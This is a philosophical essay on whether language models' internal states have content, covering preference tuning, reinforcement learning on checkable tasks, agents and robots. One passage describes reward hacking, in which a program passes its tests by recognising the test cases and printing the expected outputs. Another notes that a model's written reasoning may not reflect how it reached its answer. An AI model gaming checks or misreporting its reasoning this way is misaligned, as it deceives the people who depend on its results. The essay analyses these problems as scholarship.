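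This counts against the view that a person needs a given sense to represent what that sense detects. Someone who has never seen anything can believe that a stop sign is red, and would be wrong to believe that it is blue. Despite the similarities, something is still missing. Xu and colleagues describe such knowledge of colour as largely conceptual, without grounding in the senses. Like Frank Jackson's Mary, a person who has always been blind doesn't know what red looks like.

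The fact that blind people can represent colour does not show that a text-only model could do so in the same way, because the model lacks every sense, not just sight. Touch and sensations inside the body give blind people much of what others learn by sight, and one brain region is active both when people look at objects and when they touch them. A blind person who hears that ripe tomatoes are red can already recognise a tomato by its feel, smell and taste. She may also need to know about colour for her own purposes, such as choosing clothes that go together, and other people will tell her when she gets it wrong.

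A blind child also learns from far less language than GPT-3 did. Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text would take 20,000 years to read. The child learns to talk about colours within a few years, presumably because she already knows a lot about the objects that have them and can ask questions. Her success shows that thoughts about colour don't require sight, but not that words would be enough for a system that had never sensed anything. Anyone who thinks they would be needs another argument, such as Chalmers's case for pure thinkers.

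Deaf children with no exposure to a sign language are in nearly the opposite position, with sight, touch and goals but no conventional language. Lupyan et al. report that these children struggle with a range of tasks, including some that involve spatial relations or working out what other people think. Adults who lose language after a stroke can have trouble recognising that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, although they can see both. Language evidently helps people notice and use what their senses provide. But a deaf child without a sign language can still reach for a cup and be wrong about where it is, so these cases don't support the view that content begins with language.

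### From information to content

The Othello transcripts contain all the information about the board before any network processes them. A simple program can work out the colour of each disc from the list of moves, so in that sense one could decode the board from the printed page. Nobody would say that the page represents the board to itself. The interventions show that the network, unlike the page, works out the board and uses the result to predict moves.

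The other studies show less. The ratings show what a model can report about how people experience things, and the comparisons with vision models show how it arranges words. Both are good evidence that text carries a lot of information about the world and that language models pick up some of it, but neither identifies a state that a model uses because of its relation to cups or colours.

Even in the Othello network, the use of a state isn't enough to make it about the board, because a state that is about something must also be able to misrepresent it. Anyone who thinks the network's states are about the board needs to explain why a mismatch with the board would be an error even when the network correctly predicts the next move in the transcript. Further training on people's judgements might make this easier to explain for chatbots, since it can penalise a false sentence even if it is exactly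 what people would write.

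## Chatbots, software agents and robots built on language models

The Othello network learned only to predict the next move, but most language models that people use today get further training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers reward it first for answers that people prefer, and then for writing programs that run and completing tasks. If learning gives states their content, each change in what is rewarded could alter what the model's states are about.

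### What happens after a model has learned to predict text

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a model that has only learned to predict text as highly capable but not very useful. If someone asks it for the capital of Poland, it may answer or continue with more quiz questions, since both are plausible text. The later stages of training differ in what counts as a better output.

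| Stage | What the model learns from | What makes an output better |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Websites, books, code and other text | It matches the next token in the text |
| Instruction tuning | Requests paired with good responses | It matches the sample response |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of responses, with a judge's choice between them | Judges prefer it |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model's own attempts | It passes a check, such as a program's tests |

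There are several methods of preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Direct preference optimization does without the reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it calculates

P = σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

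where π₀ is the probability that the model gave a response before this stage and π is the probability it gives now. The number β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make P larger.

Suppose someone asks whether uranium glows green, and the judge prefers "No, it's a silvery metal" to "Yes, it does". At the start of training π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and P is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, the bracket becomes log 4, and P rises to 0.8 (with β set to 1 and natural logarithms). No term in the formula refers to uranium, so uranium makes a difference only if it is part of why the judge preferred one answer.

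### Whether people's judgements can tie a state to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank responses only by accuracy. Training then strengthens whatever in the model made accurate answers more likely. If a state helped in this way by carrying information about uranium, it acquires the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents when uranium isn't as the state indicates. A chatbot that often makes things up can still have states with this function, just as an animal's alarm can be about predators despite many false alarms.

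In Williams's story, Poland quietly moves its capital. The outdated answer "Warsaw" would then be an error for a model that had been through this kind of tuning but not for a pure text predictor, even if both models gave it for the same internal reasons.

A state that carries information about uranium probably comes from pre-training, which is usually by far the largest stage, and so exists before preference tuning. Dretske's account of learning allows for this, because a state can carry information first and get its function later, when learning puts it in control of behaviour. Preference tuning could likewise give an existing state control over an answer.

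The judges are a bigger problem. A judge who thinks that uranium glows green will reward the wrong answer, so training rewards agreement with the judge. The same problem arose for the engineers who wanted an agent to find food but rewarded it for reaching green patches. If the judges rely on memory, a state that tracks common opinion about uranium can be rewarded. If they look up each answer in a chemistry handbook, answers based on common opinion will sometimes be marked wrong, and a state that tracks uranium itself will do better. Judges may also prefer an answer because it sounds confident or agrees with them.

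The argument therefore works only where accuracy explains which responses the judges preferred. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something close to this when they limit their claim to subjects on which the tuning emphasised accuracy. They add that developers usually also tune for helpfulness and harmlessness, which also depend on the world. For example, advice about a dripping tap is helpful only if following it stops the drip. But a judge who reads the advice without trying it is again rewarding what sounds helpful.

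### Whether preference tuning is too small a step

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that human feedback might in principle give a model functions that involve the world, but he doubts that it gives the model's states content. He thinks it would be odd if "a relatively marginal procedure", which had been available for years, made the difference between having content and lacking it. He points out that fine-tuning isn't why today's models are so impressive. When GPT-3 appeared, it did better on a range of tests than earlier models that had been fine-tuned for them, and performance like this made people ask about content in the first place.

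Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that he has confused two questions. They aim to explain how a model's states come to have content, so they don't have to explain why it performs well. Many simple animals have states with content, while a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states. A small amount of training can change what counts as an error even if it hardly changes what the model can do.

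The reply seems right that what first made people curious about a system needn't be what gives its states content. But Grindrod's sense that something is odd here has another source, which the reply doesn't address. Suppose that after pre-training a state already tracks uranium and influences the model's answers. If the state acquires its content only in preference tuning, the model could give the same answer through the same process before and after tuning, but only the later answer would involve a state about uranium. This is a milder version of the problem with the lucky language model. Anyone who thinks history determines content has to accept such cases. They would be less common if the argument from pre-training is right, because the state could then have been about uranium before preference tuning.

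The objection also raises the question of how much preference tuning changes a model. If tuning mostly teaches the model to be polite, it gives no new function to states related to uranium. Researchers could compare a model before and after tuning to see which states gained influence over its answers. A model's states might have this kind of content for some subjects but not others.

Grindrod is sceptical that a language model's internal states have content, but he argues that its words can be meaningful because the language already exists, and that theories of linguistic meaning suit language models better than theories of mental content. His argument about internal states uses an artificial language whose expressions stand for nothing. He says that a model trained on such a language would probably still become good at predicting it, so learning to predict doesn't require any connection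 with the world. That is true of the artificial language, which gives the model nothing to track. But English text has hidden causes, and a model may learn to predict it by tracking some of them.

Grindrod's premise has also become harder to defend since 2024. Millière and Buckner report that the most advanced models now get further training that teaches them to write out a series of steps before answering. These models consistently do better on reasoning problems than ordinary language models, so training after the prediction stage now accounts for part of what makes language models impressive.

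### Rewards for results that a computer can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek described training of this kind in its 2025 paper on the R1 model. DeepSeek rewarded the model when its final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer. For programming problems, the model's program was run on test cases, so no person had to judge either kind of answer.

In this kind of training, the program runs and the result affects the model. This supplies some of what Bender and Koller said was missing from a model trained on Java code without ever seeing what any program does. The model may learn only whether each attempt passed, but many attempts together give it a lot of information about what programs do.

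Suppose a model has a state that becomes active when a list in the program it is writing might be empty, and this state makes it add a line to handle empty lists. Training strengthens the connection between the state and the added line, because programs with the line pass the tests and programs without it crash. According to teleosemantics, the state then has the function of indicating that the list might be empty, and it is wrong if it is active when the list can't be empty. Its content concerns a particular list in a program rather than the word "list" or how people use it. Getting a program to run is also a non-communicative goal.

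The new functions may be limited to states that helped the model with lists, files and equations. There is no reason why states about cups or uranium should gain anything from them. This training could give a model states about its own programs while leaving its states for "cup" with only whatever content they got from text.

Training with tests, like training with human judges, may reward something other than what the developers want. A program can pass its tests without solving the problem, by recognising the test cases and printing the expected outputs. If enough such programs earn rewards, the states that produce them will be about the tests. In the green-patch example, the engineers could avoid this by rewarding the agent only when it found food. Here the developers would need tests that only a working program could pass, and these are hard to write.

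Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the steps a model writes before answering can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct. Models have even done better after training on steps that were invalid or nonsensical. This is less surprising if the reward depends only on the final answer, because training will then strengthen any steps that help, whatever they mean in English. The step "the list is empty", for example, could have a function quite different from recording that a list is empty. So one can't safely infer the content of a model's internal states from what it writes about its own reasoning.

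### Error messages, screenshots and captions

Developers also connect language models to tools such as code editors and web browsers. These systems, usually called agents, carry out tasks in many steps and receive results along the way. In 2025, for example, OpenAI introduced its Computer-Using Agent, which takes screenshots as input and controls a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI said that it trained the agent partly with reinforcement learning.

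A software agent built on a language model can arguably perceive some things through text, but it does not perceive most of what it reads about. When an agent's program fails, the agent receives an error message. A programmer chose the words in advance, but nobody is telling the agent anything. A fault that has just occurred in the program caused the message to appear, much as the temperature causes a thermometer reading, so there is a good case for counting the message as perception of the program. If the agent opens a news report about a flood, it perceives the web page in the same sense, but it learns about the flood only through a reporter's words.

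Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that receiving pictures doesn't guarantee content about what they show. One example is CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match pictures with their captions. They doubt that its states are about dogs or cups, because they see no clear standard of success in its training beyond making the right match. Other systems attach an image-processing network to a language model whose own connections stay fixed. The added part learns to convert pictures into a form the language model can use. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such a system keeps whatever content the language model had but gets no new content about the world from the pictures.

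Their verdict on CLIP is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello. A dog in front of a camera helps cause both the picture and the caption, so a state that tracks dogs should help the network match the two, much as a state that tracks the board helps the Othello network predict moves. They could answer that CLIP can succeed by using any feature that pictures and captions share, whether or not it has to do with dogs. But that is also a reason to doubt that the Othello network's states are about the board. An experiment might show that one network relies more on such shortcuts than the other, but the training objectives alone don't show this.

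### Two ways to put a language model in a robot

Google's SayCan, from 2022, chooses a robot's actions from a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". A language model estimates how likely each skill's description is as the next step in carrying out an order. A separate network estimates how likely each skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation. The robot multiplies the two numbers for each skill and tries the skill with the highest result.

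Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink, and no sponge is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If the other network gives these actions a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of success, respectively, the products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

The language model has no information about whether a sponge is in view. It isn't trained on what the robot does, so if the robot dropped the sponge ten times today, the model would still give the same numbers tomorrow. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, its states therefore have the same content as before it was part of a robot. The robot now uses those states to choose actions, but on this theory that later use doesn't give them a new function. The network that estimates the chance of success is a much better candidate for having states about sponges, because it learned from both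 successful and failed attempts.

RT-2, also from Google, and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, each started as a model that could process pictures and text. Their developers then trained them to take a camera image and an instruction and produce the robot's next movement, coded as a series of tokens. This training changes the connections inside the model, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think it plausibly gives some of the model's states new functions. For example, a state that carries information about where a cup is helps the model move the arm to the cup, and training strengthens the state for that reason.

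The way RT-2 and OpenVLA were trained makes it less certain that their states are about objects such as a cup. Both models learned from recorded demonstrations, in most of which a person was controlling a robot. Training compared the model's predicted movement with the recorded one, and didn't check whether the predicted movement would have lifted the cup. So one could say that the states are about what the operator does next, as a sceptic says that the Othello network's states are about the transcript. The answer is also similar. The operator moved the arm towards the cup because the cup was there, so a model that keeps track of the cup will predict the movement better. It is therefore reasonable to interpret the states as being about the cup, but the case would be stronger for a robot that learned from the success and failure of its own attempts.

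In 2025 Bear Häon and colleagues intervened on the internal states of two robot models, OpenVLA and Pi0. They looked for activation patterns that corresponded to words in the models' vocabulary, and found some related to speed and direction. By strengthening these patterns while a robot was working, they changed how it moved, in simulation and with a real arm.

It seems that some patterns associated with words had come to influence movement, which doesn't happen when a language model is simply attached to a robot. The experiment is better evidence about states that direct action than about states that describe the robot's surroundings. To test states that describe, researchers could alter one to indicate that a cup on the right was on the left, and see where the arm went. This would be like the experiments in which an edited activation sent the maze agent to a place with no cheese. Even if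 the arm went left, researchers would need to know what the training had favoured to say that the state was about the cup.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, leaves out the instruction a user would normally give. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares. The player has a few actions, such as moving in four directions or selecting a square, but has to find out what they do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

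A language model can receive the grid as rows of numbers, each standing for a colour. This input is unlike sight, as were the coded grid that the Sokoban agent received and the coordinates and movement readings that guided the blind agents through houses. The numbers change because the game changes, often as a result of the model's last action, and nobody is describing the game to the model. That is enough for the model to perceive the game, unless perception requires sense organs or conscious experience. If it does, the Sokoban agent didn't perceive its board either.

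The leading models scored below 1% when the test was released. Even a high score would be hard to interpret. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game, and a harness can also keep records of earlier moves. Some of the information needed to win may then be in those records rather than in any lasting state of the model. Researchers would have to examine how the model used the records to know whether its own states represented the game.

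A high score would still be evidence that the system has picked up information about how each game works, because it must do so to play many unfamiliar games well. Richens and colleagues' theorem supports a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue many long-term goals. In both cases, however, the system could have this information without having any state that it uses because of what that state is about. Probes and interventions could help settle whether it has such a state. For example, researchers could find a state that seems to indicate that a door is locked, reverse it, and see whether the model still looks for a key.

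Winning also doesn't give a state a function in the way that training does. The model's connections stay the same while it plays, so a win doesn't strengthen the states that led to it. If those states have content, a teleosemanticist would normally trace it to earlier training, in which similar states helped with other tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt might itself select among a model's states. This is more promising here than when the prompt is a list of examples, because the game gives the model feedback when an action fails. But it still needs evidence that this feedback selects among states as learning does.

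An interpretationist has less reason to wait for such experiments. If we can predict the model's moves well by treating it as wanting to open the door and believing the door is locked, that is good evidence that it has these attitudes. But a total score doesn't show whether such predictions are accurate, because two players can have the same score and make quite different mistakes.

### Whether these systems have goals of their own

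A model can have states with content without wanting anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions for representing the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. On nearly every theory, beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. Whether models have them could matter for ethics, since on one important view a being can be harmed when its desires go unsatisfied, though Goldstein and Levinstein add that consciousness may be needed too.

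One reason for doubt is that a language model only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that text is enough, since a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. They also describe experiments by Mei and colleagues in which chatbots played economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously been the player who accepts or refuses. This suggests that it adapted its strategy, but the earlier round also changed the text the model was responding to, which might be a simpler explanation.

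Agents that write software provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's requirements and believes that the fault is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications:

- **Instructions.** The user's prompt sets the agent's goal.
- **Memory.** Each session may start with no memory of the last, so the agent doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs.
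- **Conflicting influences.** Pre-training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all affect what the agent does, and they may not add up to one set of goals.

The first complication matters less for content than for desire. A state can get its function from a goal that someone else chose, as the states of the green-patch agent can. But wanting something may take more than being trained or told to bring it about. Millière and Buckner discuss a 2025 proposal by Butlin, who counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose actions because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably can. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most of these systems don't have desires by this standard, because their designers specify their goals.

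Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious problem. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour.

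The idea of a single hidden goal is hard to disprove, since almost any answer can be explained as an attempt to please somebody. It would be more convincing if it could be used to predict which of two answers a model would give to a particular user. The idea of many agents fits the evidence more easily, but it implies that each agent's desires are very short-lived, and it wouldn't explain why a model changes course within one conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves call for more research into how far a model's strategies stay the same when the prompt changes.

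In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that this kind of stability belongs in an account of agency. His example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. To achieve either, the person needs to weigh one against the other fairly consistently. Someone who eats everything in sight one moment and gives up food to impress the same friends the next undermines both goals. Shea calls the absence of such self-defeating behaviour "coherence". He treats it as a matter of degree and notes that people are often incoherent too.

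A software agent can fail in the same way. Suppose a user asks for a program that is both fast and easy to read. The agent makes the program faster with complicated code, then replaces the code because it is hard to read, then puts it back because the program is slow. Each step might be a sensible way to achieve one of the goals, and better planning would only make each change more efficient. Shea says that as the mechanisms for pursuing goals become more complex, mechanisms that keep behaviour coherent are needed more.

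Some theories assign content by interpreting a system's behaviour. On these theories, a system must be fairly coherent to have content, because otherwise no set of beliefs and desires will make sense of what it does. Shea points out that theories on which identifiable internal states carry content have no such requirement, so he adds coherence as a condition on being an agent, not on having content. If he is right, unstable behaviour is a reason to doubt that a chatbot has goals of its own, but a much weaker reason to doubt that its states are about anything. A chatbot that tells one user that uranium is silvery and another that it glows green may have no settled belief about uranium, but its internal states may still have misrepresented uranium in the second conversation.
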